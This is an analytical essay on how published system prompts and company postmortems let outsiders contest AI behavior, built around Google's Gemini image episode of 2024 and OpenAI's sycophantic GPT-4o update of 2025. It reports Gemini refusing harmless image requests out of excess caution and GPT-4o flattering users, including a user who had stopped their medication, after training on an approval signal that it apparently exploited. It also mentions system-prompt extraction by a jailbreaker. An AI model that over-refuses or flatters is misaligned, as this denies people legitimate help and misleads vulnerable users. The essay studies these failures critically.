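# Published system prompts and incident postmortems as material for contesting AI behavior

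## What system prompts and postmortems disclose, and what contesting a decision requires

A system prompt is the text that a developer puts before every conversation with an AI model to tell it how to behave. A postmortem is a company's public account of what happened in an incident, why it happened, why nobody caught it in time, and what will change. Between 2024 and 2026, Google (which makes the chatbot Gemini), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok) each published system prompts, postmortems, or both. People outside these companies have used the documents to contest how a model behaves, that is, to bring an objection, with reasons, to someone who can answer it or change the behavior.

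How much such a document helps depends on what caused the behavior. A system prompt is only one of several things that shape a chatbot's answer.

### The layers behind an answer

Developers first pretrain the models in these chatbots to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing. The resulting model can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company first tunes the model on examples of good answers. It then has the model write its own responses, rates them with scores called reward signals, and uses those scores to make some responses more likely and others less. All of this training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Nobody can read rules directly from the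 weights as they could from a written document.

The later layers don't change the model's weights. One is the system prompt, which may have more than one author. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) describes an arrangement in which the developer writes a base layer, a business that builds on the model adds its own instructions, and the person typing usually sees neither. Descriptions of the tools the model can use, such as web search, come next, with directions for using them. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reports that a leaked copy of the prompt contained 6,471 tokens (word fragments) of instructions for the search tool alone. None of them appeared in the version that Anthropic had published. The model also takes in any text the tools fetch and any notes the product has kept about the user from earlier chats.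 Finally, separate software may check an answer and block it.

A company's published prompt can differ from the operative prompt, which is everything the model receives, including tool descriptions and feature-specific blocks. According to *System prompts*, the page that introduces Anthropic's published prompts, for current models the company publishes only one version, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off.

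A single line in a system prompt can change what a chatbot recommends. Suppose a customer tells a phone company's support chatbot that she uses about 3 gigabytes of data a month and asks which plan to take. The system prompt tells the model to answer questions about the company's plans, and the chatbot recommends Basic, the cheapest plan, which includes 5 gigabytes. Then the company adds a line: "When customers ask about plans, recommend Plus." The chatbot now answers the same question by saying that Plus would suit her well, since she would never have to worry about running out of data. The reply contains nothing false, but it also gives her no sign that the line was added.

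Neumann and colleagues measured an effect of this sort in six commercial models. For 50 demographic groups, they put the information about a person's group in the system prompt, put it in the user's message, or left it out. Every model described groups with more bias when the information was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, and the difference was greater in larger models. Rankings of who should get a scarce resource could also shift further from the baseline. The user of a finished product cannot run that comparison because she cannot see or change the system prompt.

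A company can add such a line in minutes, because the model processes the system prompt afresh in each conversation. To get the same change through training, the company would have to gather examples or scores, run the training, test the new model for side effects and move its users over. When OpenAI repaired a flattering ChatGPT update in April 2025, staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage. Even going back to an earlier model, which needed no new training, took around 24 hours. Because system prompts can change so quickly, the text a critic read yesterday may no longer be in use. Dated versions therefore matter, and a critic can often learn more from a diff (a line-by-line comparison of two versions) than from either version alone.

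Reading a prompt still does not establish what the model will do. Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Prompt Governance?*, reviewed 287 papers on instructions of this kind and found conflicting results: spelling out values reduced unsafe answers in some studies, but in others models remained unsafe for certain uses despite explicit safety directions. The researchers warn that governments that regulate the wording of prompts may gain a "false sense of control". A published instruction is good evidence of what the company wanted but weaker evidence of what the model does. Evidence of what the company wanted is nearly all the phone company's customer needs, since her complaint is about its intention. But if a model flatters its users because of how the company trained it, the prompt may not show the cause, and outsiders depend on the company to explain it.

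### Postmortems

Companies have mostly borrowed the form of that explanation from software engineering. The word "postmortem" comes from medicine, and O'Reilly's *Postmortems* attributes its appeal to some engineers' habit of calling a stopped program dead. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of the company's handbook on keeping large services running, defines a postmortem as a written record of an incident, its impact, what engineers did to resolve it, its root causes, and the follow-up work meant to keep it from recurring.

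Google's made-up sample postmortem, reproduced in Medrano Llama (2022), concerns a search service for Shakespeare's works. After somebody discovers a new sonnet, interest soars and the service goes down for 66 minutes, losing about 1.21 billion queries. The cause is very high load combined with a fault that used up resources each time a search failed. A full postmortem adds a timeline, from which a reader can work out how long the problem lasted before anyone acted. It also explains why tests or alarms missed the problem and lists repairs.

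Willison wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that OpenAI's account of the flattering update, which has the same title, reminded him of "a good outage postmortem", except that the incident was a bug in an AI's personality. The comparison is fair in form, since the account has dates, a tentative cause, an explanation of why the tests looked fine, and a list of changes.

Some things change, though, when postmortems cover behavior instead of outages. Inside Google, senior engineers review a draft and ask whether the analysis of the cause went deep enough. Readers of a public postmortem don't have the logs to answer that question. Google's postmortems are also "blameless" by policy, a custom that began in healthcare and aviation. The writer assumes that everyone involved meant well and acted reasonably on what they knew. This assumption makes sense among colleagues who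 need to admit mistakes, but an outsider may want to dispute it.

A server outage is a failure by any standard, but a chatbot that agrees too readily has failed only if it was meant to behave differently, so someone has to specify the intended behavior. OpenAI does this in its Model Spec, a published document on how its models should behave. The document discourages sycophancy, meaning pleasing or agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives one reason for publishing it: a public target helps people tell "whether a behavior is a bug or a feature".

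### What a person needs in order to contest a decision

The phone customer could not contest the advice she got because she did not know there was anything to contest. She would need to know of grounds for a challenge, either the added line itself or at least solid evidence that the chatbot steers people toward Plus. She would also need a standard to judge the advice by, such as a promise by the company to recommend the cheapest plan that fits, or a rule of consumer law. Someone would have to be obliged to answer her, and a remedy would have to be possible, such as a refund, a corrected prompt or an order to stop.

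Published prompts and postmortems mainly supply the ground for contesting a decision, with postmortems providing more detail about causes. A document like the Model Spec supplies a standard, sometimes a precise one. In it, OpenAI commits never to use system messages in its own products, including ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity. If a ChatGPT prompt contained a line like the phone company's, anyone with both texts could question whether OpenAI was keeping that commitment. Other parts are harder to hold the company to. OpenAI says that the Spec is partly a target, usually zero to three months ahead of its models, and that training may lag behind the text or generalize in unintended ways. This is candid, but it also lets the company answer many complaints by saying that the model has not caught up yet.

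Publishing information, however much, does not create an obligation to answer. Public authorities are the natural comparison here because they have long worked under such obligations.

### Why public authorities give reasons

Article 41 of the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights (2012), on the right to good administration, includes "the obligation of the administration to give reasons for ...". It also entitles people to be heard before the administration takes an individual measure against them, to see their file, and to have the Union make good any damage its institutions cause. Craig, in the legal commentary *Article 41*, finds several purposes behind the duty to give reasons. The duty lets people affected by a measure learn why the authority adopted it, makes officials more likely to think a choice through because they know they must explain it, and allows a court to review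 the decision, for instance to determine whether it was disproportionate. The reasons must therefore be clear enough for the people concerned to understand them and for the court to review the decision, though they need not cover every point of fact and law.

In an old case described in Craig's commentary, Germany asked the European Commission for permission to import 450,000 hectolitres of wine, for making a spirit, at an earlier, lower rate of duty. The Commission allowed 100,000, saying that Europe produced plenty of wine and that a larger quota would seriously disturb the market. The Court of Justice found these reasons too vague because they did not make clear how big the surplus was or why the disturbance would follow. The court could test the stated reasons for gaps without forming its own view of the wine trade. If the Commission had given only a figure, the court would have had much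 less to examine.

Courts have also linked knowing the reasons for a decision to being able to challenge it in cases where more was at stake for one person. According to the summary of *UNECTEF v Heylens And Others*, a 1987 judgment of the same court, a worker must be able to go to court and find out the reasons if a state refuses to recognize a foreign diploma the worker needs recognized. In Britain, the House of Lords' *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex p. Doody* (1993) concerned prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. The Home Secretary set how long they had to serve before they were considered for parole. According to the case notes in Oxford University Press's *Reasons*, the judges quashed his decisions and required him to disclose his reasoning, including any departure from the period that judges had recommended, so that a prisoner could mount an effective challenge.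 English law still imposes no general duty to give reasons. A later judgment in the case-law archive BAILII cites *Doody* for this point and adds that fairness may require reasons in particular circumstances.

### Companies are not public authorities

The comparison is weaker because OpenAI and xAI are private companies, while Article 41 binds EU institutions and related principles bind member states when they act within EU law. The companies mostly don't have to give users reasons, no court is set up to review a system prompt as such, and a dissatisfied user, unlike a prisoner, can go elsewhere.

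The usual reply is that these systems affect very many people, often in important matters, and that a single edit can reach all of them overnight. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for an individual right to contest AI decisions, modeled on due process, the American guarantee of fair procedure. Their examples include loans and university admissions, where private bodies often decide. The law already requires companies to answer some challenges. American credit card issuers must address charges that customers dispute, and EU data protection law lets people contest certain automated decisions, including those made by private firms.

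These rights attach to a decision about one person, but a line in a system prompt looks more like a general rule. In public law, as Craig explains, the right to be heard covers only individual measures. The duty to give reasons also covers general rules, but an account of the rule's purpose and background may be enough. A published prompt often contains less than that, since it may give the rule without explaining why the company adopted it. Because a prompt applies generally, there is also a case for letting people object together, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine*, on AI in government, points out that even a challenge to one decision may expose an error that runs through the whole system.

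These companies' reach is a good reason to want explanations from them, but it does not by itself oblige them to give any. Where disclosure is voluntary, the company chooses what to publish and when to stop. Four questions therefore apply to each disclosure.

A company may disclose a rule, a cause or a promise, and each is useful for a different kind of objection. The standards for judging disclosure can be modest. One criterion in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on openness, is whether a developer discloses the default system prompt for at least one distribution channel.

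Asking a chatbot for its system prompt is an unreliable way for outsiders to check it, since some prompts instruct the model to keep them confidential. Leaked copies offer some help. *AISPA* (2026), an audit of system prompts from public collections of leaks, compared copies of the same product's prompt across collections and found high overlap, but could not fully verify that they matched the versions in use.

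A programmer with a blog, a paying customer and a state attorney general can all object to an AI system's behavior by quoting the same sentence from a published system prompt or postmortem, but only some of them can compel a reply.

Contesting a decision also requires knowing what the company changed. It may have edited a line of the system prompt, withdrawn a model, or only promised to test better. A change that follows a complaint may already have been planned, so the order of events doesn't prove that the complaint caused it.

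## Google's explanation of Gemini's images of people, February 2024

In early February 2024 Google added image generation to its chatbot Gemini, until then called Bard. Gemini took a user's description and passed a request to a separate image model, Imagen 2. About three weeks later Google switched off pictures of people, apologized and published a short explanation. The explanation gave causes but quoted none of the instructions behind the images.

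### The images and the pause

Complaints began almost at once, and Know Your Meme's *Google Gemini "Diverse" Prompt Injection* (2024) traces an early one to 9 February, when a Reddit user asked Gemini for a blonde, blue-eyed Scandinavian woman and got what the user described as an Indian woman with dyed hair. On 19 February a post on X received millions of views. Its author had asked for women from Australia, America, Britain and Germany, and Gemini had mostly drawn women of color.

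Requests for images of historical people caused the most trouble. The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024) reports that when a user requested a portrait of an American Founding Father, Gemini produced images of a Native American man in a headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another dark-skinned man, all in colonial dress. Other users posted images of a female pope and of Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniform.

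Gemini also refused some requests for images of white people. It would produce a "glamour shot" of a Chinese, Jewish or South African couple but not of a white one, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

Nobody outside Google knew how often this happened. A Washington Post reporter who asked Gemini for pictures of a beautiful woman, an engineer and a teacher, among others, did get white people. The Associated Press noted in *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* that it could not verify which prompts had produced the images of founders and soldiers.

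On Wednesday 21 February Google said that showing a wide range of people was "generally a good thing" but that Gemini was "missing the mark here". Google paused Gemini's images of people the next morning. On Friday Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president in charge of Google's search engine, published the company's explanation.

### Raghavan's two causes

Raghavan (2024) began *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* by explaining that Google has users all over the world, who may like to see a range of people when they ask for football players. Google also wanted users who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, to get exactly that.

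Raghavan gave two reasons why this had not happened. First, Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Second, the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" over time, and it misclassified harmless requests as sensitive and refused them.

In the first of these, Google admits that something its staff did caused the false images. But "tuning" can mean further training or adjusting a written instruction that a critic could in principle read. Many outside observers thought Gemini had been given a written instruction to rewrite people's requests.

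### How a request can change before it reaches the image model

A short request leaves most of a picture undecided, so a language model often fills in the details first. Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, observed this in OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3. When they typed "generate a banana", the system expanded the request into a paragraph about a ripe, unpeeled banana on a white background, then made the picture from that paragraph.

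This step is also a convenient place to influence who appears in a picture. When the two researchers asked for "a group of rich people", the rewritten request began with "A diverse group of elegantly dressed people", and slightly fewer than half of 20 images showed some variety in skin tone. When they asked only for "rich people", the typical rewritten request did not mention diversity, and the images generally showed little of it. Adding "a group of" seemed to trigger the rule, though the phrase has nothing to do with race.

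Developers had a reason to want a rule like this. Baum and Villasenor asked DALL-E for "a successful person" 20 times and got 20 people who appeared to be young white men, although none of the rewritten requests mentioned ethnicity, gender or age. The bias was in the image model, and adding a few words to each request costs far less than retraining the model.

OpenAI had announced a similar fix in July 2022. According to the wording quoted in McKay's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, the fix applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, "like 'firefighter'". Read literally, that condition excludes the white veterinarian but includes "a pope" and "a Viking", which name no race, so a rule like this can easily leave the gap Raghavan described.

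### The evidence that Gemini rewrote requests

Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told The Washington Post that Google might be adding ethnic terms to requests behind the scenes, so that "portrait of a chef" became "portrait of a chef who is Indigenous". Or, she said, it might be generating more images than it displayed and moving those with darker-skinned people to the front. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

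Most of the available evidence favors the first mechanism. McKay reports that two weeks before the pause, the AI specialist Peter Gostev shared a prompt that got Gemini to reveal its instructions for images. Gostev observed that Google explicitly added ethnicities to users' requests. Other people asked Gemini what it was doing. The Daily Wire's *Just when you think the Google Gemini AI story can't get any worse* includes an exchange in which Gemini answered, after some prodding, that it had added words such as "diverse" and "South Asian" to a request for a leprechaun. That answer is weak evidence on its own, because a chatbot can describe a mechanism that doesn't exist, particularly when the user has hinted at the answer.

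Some of Gemini's responses suggest that words were added to users' requests, which reordering finished images would not do. One user asked for a picture of the founders of Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip company. Gemini declined, but offered a description that included "the diverse ethnicities and genders you mentioned". The user's visible request mentioned neither, though Gemini also wrote that it was "still" unable to help, so the screenshot may leave out an earlier exchange. Users also found that when they asked for a picture with a sign in it, the sign could include words they had never typed.

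Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* tested ImageFX, a Google tool that also used Imagen 2 but did not go through Gemini. When asked for people from medieval England, ImageFX drew them in line with the historical record. This was a rough ablation, a test that removes a component to see whether the behavior changes. It covered few requests, and ImageFX may have had its own settings, but the result suggests that the problem lay in what Gemini added.

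The most detailed account is in *Google's Culture of Fear*, a Pirate Wires article that is openly hostile to Google's diversity programs. Unnamed employees told Solana that Google used a smaller language model solely to rewrite image requests. They said Google had trained it on examples that another model generated from a pages-long diversity "preamble", and that it turned a request for an auto mechanic into several requests, each specifying a different ethnicity.

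If these employees were right, "tuning" and "rewriting" are both accurate descriptions, and much of the written rule had been trained into the small model's weights. Publishing Gemini's own system prompt might then have revealed only part of the rule. Gemini very probably did rewrite requests, but Raghavan neither confirmed nor denied this in his post.

### Hallucination, caution and what they fail to explain

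Near the end of the post, Raghavan reminded readers that hallucinations are a known problem with all large language models, and that sometimes "the AI just gets things wrong". A hallucination is something false that a model makes up, such as a court case that never took place. Raghavan did not attribute any particular image to hallucination, but many readers would make the connection because the post was explaining false images.

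Hallucination does not explain the historical pictures well. Random mistakes would have varied, but the images that users posted mostly erred in the same direction, and the same image model apparently got medieval England right when Gemini was not involved. Raghavan had given a better explanation a few paragraphs earlier. Staff chose a general rule and wrote no exception to it, so it produced a Black soldier in a 1943 German uniform even if nobody at Google wanted that image. The difference affects what a critic can ask for, since a company can change a rule it chose, while users are usually expected to put up with hallucinations.

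Raghavan also wrote that he could not promise Gemini would never again produce embarrassing or offensive results. Sourojit Ghosh, a University of Washington researcher who studies bias in image generators, told the Associated Press that this was disappointing. Ghosh thought accurate or inoffensive results were "a fairly low bar" for a company with Google's data and experience.

The second cause, excessive caution, explains some of the refusals. When Associated Press reporters tested Gemini on the day of the post, it declined to draw the Arab Spring, the George Floyd protests or Tiananmen Square. Caution explains the results for couples less well, because a model that was overcautious about ethnicity in general should have refused to draw the Chinese couple too.

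Gemini's own stated reasons don't explain its refusals. BGR's *Google Gemini Product Lead's Resurfaced Tweets May Explain The Chatbot's 'Forced Diversity'* reproduces a reply in which Gemini refused to depict "a white man" on the grounds that the request specified an ethnicity. That cannot have been the whole rule, because Gemini treated requests for other ethnicities differently, which was what angered many critics most. Raghavan said Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse images of any particular group, but this explains only what Google intended, not what caused the difference.

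"Over time" is also vague. A model's weights do not change on their own after training ends, so if Gemini grew more cautious, somebody had probably changed its training, its instructions or a filter. TRPlane's *Google admits it lost control of image-generating AI* objects to this phrasing because the model did not make itself.

### What the post left out

Raghavan gave an apology, two causes and a promise of "extensive testing" before images of people came back. Google's own engineering handbook calls for much more than this after a server outage, and the items he left out are the ones a critic would most want.

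The instruction is the obvious one. Raghavan quoted none of it and gave no example of a request that had gone wrong.

Raghavan also did not say who had approved the tuning. A company that writes blameless postmortems will not name individuals, but it can still say which team reviewed the feature and what that team was supposed to check.

Google also said nothing about tests before the launch. Soon afterwards, its cofounder Sergey Brin said that Google had "definitely messed up", mostly through a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who ‘kind of came out of retirement’ to work on AI*). Solana's sources claimed instead that the team had received warnings about the problem before launch. An outsider would need the test records to know whether Google failed to look for the fault or found it and went ahead anyway.

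Finally, Google's explanation only partly defines the standard for the repaired version. Raghavan said that people who ask for a specific type of person, or for people in a specific historical setting, should get an accurate picture. That settles what Gemini should do with a request for a white veterinarian, but not with a request for "a pope". The Washington Post pointed out that the Catholic Church bars women from the office, but that several cardinals then considered contenders were Black men from African countries. The standard leaves unclear whether an image of a Black pope is an error or an acceptable depiction of a possible future pope.

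Jack Krawczyk, a senior product director for Gemini, had written on X that Google would keep showing a range of people for open-ended requests and would adjust its handling of historical ones. The statement, which Ars Technica's *Google’s hidden AI diversity prompts lead to outcry over historically inaccurate images* (2024) quotes in full, includes no rule for distinguishing open-ended requests from historical ones.

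### Political bias or a clumsy repair

Critics on the right thought Google was imposing its politics. Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called Gemini's programming racist and "anti-civilizational". The investor Paul Graham called the images a self-portrait of Google's bureaucratic culture. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, could understand Google's sensitivity about imaginary scenes but objected that many of these images were "about actual history". He went on to call for Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to resign.

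The criticism of Gemini's images of people has considerable merit. Google admitted that it had tuned the model deliberately, and the refusals disfavored one group, white people. It is also fair to ask how Gemini passed review when it struggled to draw a white Founding Father.

The claim that Google meant to falsify history is much weaker. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* argues that Gemini's ideological conditioning was deliberate, but the argument had to be based on Google's technical paper on Gemini. That paper can show that Google cared about diversity, but the rewriting instruction is needed to determine whether anyone intended Gemini to produce images of racially diverse Nazis.

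Other critics accepted the aim but criticized the method. Mitchell wanted companies to curate their training data properly so they would not need to patch the results. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer (*Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures*) that the fix "wasn't exactly elegant" and that the staff responsible probably lacked the resources to do it properly in the time they had. Criticism also came from the left. The Verge, in a passage quoted by Ars Technica, pointed out that some of the pictures effectively erased the history of race and gender discrimination.

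The missing exception for historical requests looks like a technical error. But deciding that an open-ended request should return a range of people is a value judgment, which Google defended in public and intended to keep, and people can reasonably object to it even when the software works. Semafor's *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (2024) therefore goes too far when it attributes the affair to technical errors in the guardrails on top of the model and not to bias.

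Google was under real pressure from investors, who had little need for its explanation. Quiroz-Gutierrez puts the selloff in shares of Google's parent company at $90 billion, and Solana puts it at over $70 billion. Share prices move for many reasons, though, and neither figure isolates the effect of the images.

At first, legislators mainly publicized the complaint. House Republicans reposted the New York Post's cover story with the caption "Joe Biden's America", and Platformer expected the subject to reach a congressional hearing. The complaint reappeared in a July 2025 US order on ideological bias in federal AI purchases.

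### Pichai's memo and the return of images of people

On 27 February Pichai wrote to staff that some of Gemini's responses had "offended our users and shown bias", which he called "completely unacceptable". Raghavan's post had not used the word "bias". Pichai promised structural changes, updated product guidelines, better launch processes, more evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail), and a review of what had happened. Semafor printed the memo and Google confirmed it, so outsiders could now quote these commitments, though the memo gave no dates for them. MPR News' *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results 'offended our users'* (2024) reported a pledge to relaunch in the coming weeks.

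Google took six months to restore Gemini's ability to generate images of people. In the meantime, Brin said that Gemini should already be "at least 80% better" on the test cases Google had covered, but nobody outside the company could tell what that figure meant without seeing the cases.

On 28 August, Google announced in *New in Gemini* that images of people would return over the following days with a new image model, Imagen 3, first for paying subscribers using English. Google listed technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and "clear product principles". It ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people, depictions of minors, and excessively violent or sexual scenes, and said users remain in control of the creative process. The post does not explain when Gemini should vary the people in a picture, which was the issue in dispute in February.

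### Objecting to a rule that nobody outside can read

Raghavan's post made some objections easier to support. After it appeared on 23 February, critics no longer had to prove that the inaccurate images came from Google's own choices rather than from users' tricks. If Gemini refused to make a picture of a white couple, the user could quote Raghavan, a senior vice president, as saying that people should get what they ask for. Once the feature returned, anyone could repeat the February requests and compare the results with that statement, without access to Google's internal systems.

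Objecting to the rule itself was harder without knowing its wording. If the instruction was "vary the ethnicity of people in every image", the fault was careless drafting, and a critic could propose an exception for historical scenes. If it already contained that exception and the model ignored it, the fault was inadequate testing. If it told the model to vary people in historical scenes too, somebody had approved a policy of inaccuracy, and the harshest critics were largely right. Raghavan's statement that the tuning "failed to account for" certain cases suggests careless drafting, but all three instructions could have produced the same images of the Founding Fathers.

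The repair was just as hard to examine. A reader with both the old and new instructions could have checked whether Google had added an exception for history, dropped the rule or softened it. Better pictures in August could not show which of these it had done, because Google had also replaced the image model. The design has since changed again. *How to prompt Gemini 2.5 Flash Image Generation for the best results* (Schmid, Kilpatrick and Fortin, 2025) describes a later Google model that handles text and images in a single step, so a critic looking for the rewriting rule today might find no separate rewriter to inspect.

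## OpenAI's account of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, April and May 2025

An update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the chatbot flatter its users. The main cause seems to have been the way OpenAI trained it, and the fault probably wasn't in any written rule. Fourteen months earlier, Google had explained how a rule for drawing people went wrong, but it hadn't published the rule. OpenAI published two accounts within a week, and the second explained much more than Google's post had.

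### Four days in April

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost immediately. Willison (2025) highlighted an exchange in which a user asked about selling literal "shit on a stick" as a gag gift and ChatGPT called the plan genius. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more worrying exchange. A user reported having stopped their medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for speaking their truth.

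By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. Staff changed the system prompt late that night, and on Monday the company began restoring an earlier version of GPT-4o. It published a short explanation on 29 April and a long one on 2 May.

### What the system prompt could and couldn't explain

The emergency change first led outsiders to suspect the system prompt. Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote. OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a well-known jailbreaker (someone who tricks models into breaking their rules) had extracted the text from before and after the change. Willison (2025) made a diff of the two. The old prompt included the words "Try to match the user's vibe", while the new one included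 instructions to be direct and "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

Willison wrote on 30 April that he had decided to believe the line about the user's vibe had caused the flattery, since OpenAI had not denied it. OpenAI then said the line was not the cause, and other observers said it had been in the prompt for much longer than the flattery had been a problem. As far as anyone knows, the diff was accurate, but it showed how OpenAI had responded to the problem, and Willison had mistaken that for evidence of the cause.

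A prompt could have only a limited effect in any case. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder (2025), argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in its weights and a prompt can't simply switch it off. OpenAI's later *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on that model's safety testing, similarly describes system prompts as less powerful than changes in training.

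McLaughlin had said that the original system message had unintended effects. The long post mentions the prompt only as a quick remedy and does not explain how that is consistent with his remark.

### The short post and the long one

OpenAI explained the cause in a couple of sentences in its short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and the model had drifted toward supportive but insincere answers. OpenAI promised better training and system prompts, more user testing before launch, a choice of default personalities, and some way to bring "democratic feedback" into ChatGPT's default behavior.

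Willison rightly called this post "relatively thin". It left out how OpenAI had used the feedback, how much the feedback had counted, and why nobody had stopped the launch. On OpenAI's forum, a user complained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)* that there was no accountability and no way to know how the model differed from one day to the next. The user also suspected that OpenAI flattered people on purpose, to make them stay longer and eventually pay.

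The long post supplied much of what was missing. In it, OpenAI described how it trains and tests updates, gave a tentative explanation of what went wrong, admitted that some of its testers had doubts, and listed the changes it would make.

The long post also changed OpenAI's account slightly. The short post describes users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a routine part of how OpenAI teaches its models, while the long one says the April update introduced a reward signal based on those ratings. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the ratings this way for the first time, having collected them for a couple of years. Both posts can be correct if OpenAI had used the ratings less directly before, but then it matters a good deal how large the change was, which OpenAI did not say.

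### How approval can outweigh candor

OpenAI trained this update in its usual order, first on examples of good answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then by scoring the model's own responses (reinforcement learning). Over many rounds of scoring, a model shifts toward whatever earns high scores, including behavior that nobody intended to reward.

Each score combines several reward signals. OpenAI mentions correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with the Model Spec, and whether users like the answer. Some signals count more than others, and the weighting matters because the most correct answer is not always the one users like best.

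OpenAI has not published how it weights or combines the signals, so the numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.6 on the main signal and 0.9 on user approval. Each reply's total is its main score plus its approval score times a weight, *w*.

| Weight on approval (*w*) | Candid reply | Flattering reply | Training favors |
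|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | Candid |
| 0.2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | Candid |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | Neither |
| 0.6 | 1.04 | 1.14 | Flattering |

With no approval signal, the candid reply scores 0.2 higher than the flattering one. The flattering reply scores 0.5 higher on approval, so the two tie when 0.5*w* = 0.2, at *w* = 0.4, and the flattering reply wins at any higher weight. The main signal still scores the candid reply higher in every row of the table, but above *w* = 0.4 it no longer determines which reply wins. This is probably what OpenAI meant when it wrote that the changes had "weakened the influence" of a primary signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

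Besides using thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the update changed how the model used memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. This could happen in the made-up example above, where the candid reply leads by 0.2. If two changes each cut that lead by 0.12, tests of either change alone would still show the candid reply ahead by 0.08. But if the effects add up, a model with both changes would prefer the flattering reply by 0.04.

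Because no users are present during training to rate answers, Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, inferred that OpenAI had trained a separate reward model to predict which answers would earn a thumbs-up. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers, one of which a person preferred, whereas a thumbs-up rates a single answer. Lambert, who writes about how companies train language models, thought the predictor had probably been too easy to exploit, and that the model had found easy ways to raise predicted approval, such as praise. OpenAI's post is consistent with this account but doesn't confirm it.

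Lambert also quotes John Schulman, an OpenAI cofounder, who thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Someone who has just proposed a business plan will find it hard to notice that praise for it is undeserved, and a thumbs-up in ChatGPT always comes from the person who wrote the prompt.

### The testers' warning

Before releasing an update, OpenAI runs four kinds of checks. Offline evaluations test the model on fixed sets of questions covering areas such as math, coding and personality. In spot checks, which staff call "vibe checks", experienced people talk to the model and judge whether it responds well. Safety evaluations can block a launch, but they mostly concern what a malicious user could do with the model. In A/B tests, OpenAI gives the new version to a small number of users and compares their reactions with those of users on the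 old version.

The offline evaluations of the April update generally looked good, and so did the A/B tests, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt "slightly off". OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec included an instruction not to be sycophantic and the company had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. It could have used an existing test, such as the sycophancy evaluation Anthropic developed in 2022 or one of the two public sets of test questions that the Georgetown brief links to.

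The safety evaluations were unlikely to catch the flattery, because the person at risk from it is not a malicious user. The A/B tests had a worse problem, because OpenAI says it judges them partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had just trained the model to earn better ratings. A model that has learned to win approval by flattery will do well on a test that measures approval, so the favorable result was hardly independent evidence. The tests were also small and short. A commentator quoted by Fortune suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that users come to hate flattery when it is everywhere.

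OpenAI trusted its measurements over its testers and launched the update. In the long post, it called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed something that its other measurements missed. This is the most valuable passage in either post for a critic, because it shows that people inside the company had noticed something before the launch and that the company overrode them, which no outsider could have shown by studying ChatGPT's answers.

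Lambert had some sympathy for OpenAI because researchers spend their careers improving measurable scores, and he estimated that the company had hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them good. He reported that a surprising number of respected people in AI believed OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering intentionally, but he thought the flattery came from a simple error in training and evaluation.

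The dispute may matter less than it seems to, because a company can end up with a flattering model without anyone wanting one if it keeps choosing the versions that users like and return to. A critic would need to know how much weight OpenAI gave to return visits when it chose this version, but the post mentions only "usage patterns", among the things the A/B tests measure.

### What the long post left out

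Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) gave more detail in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation published in November 2025 and based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI had tested several candidate versions and that the winner was known internally as HH. Four employees said that users preferred HH's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. By then, the return rate had become an important measure for the team running ChatGPT.

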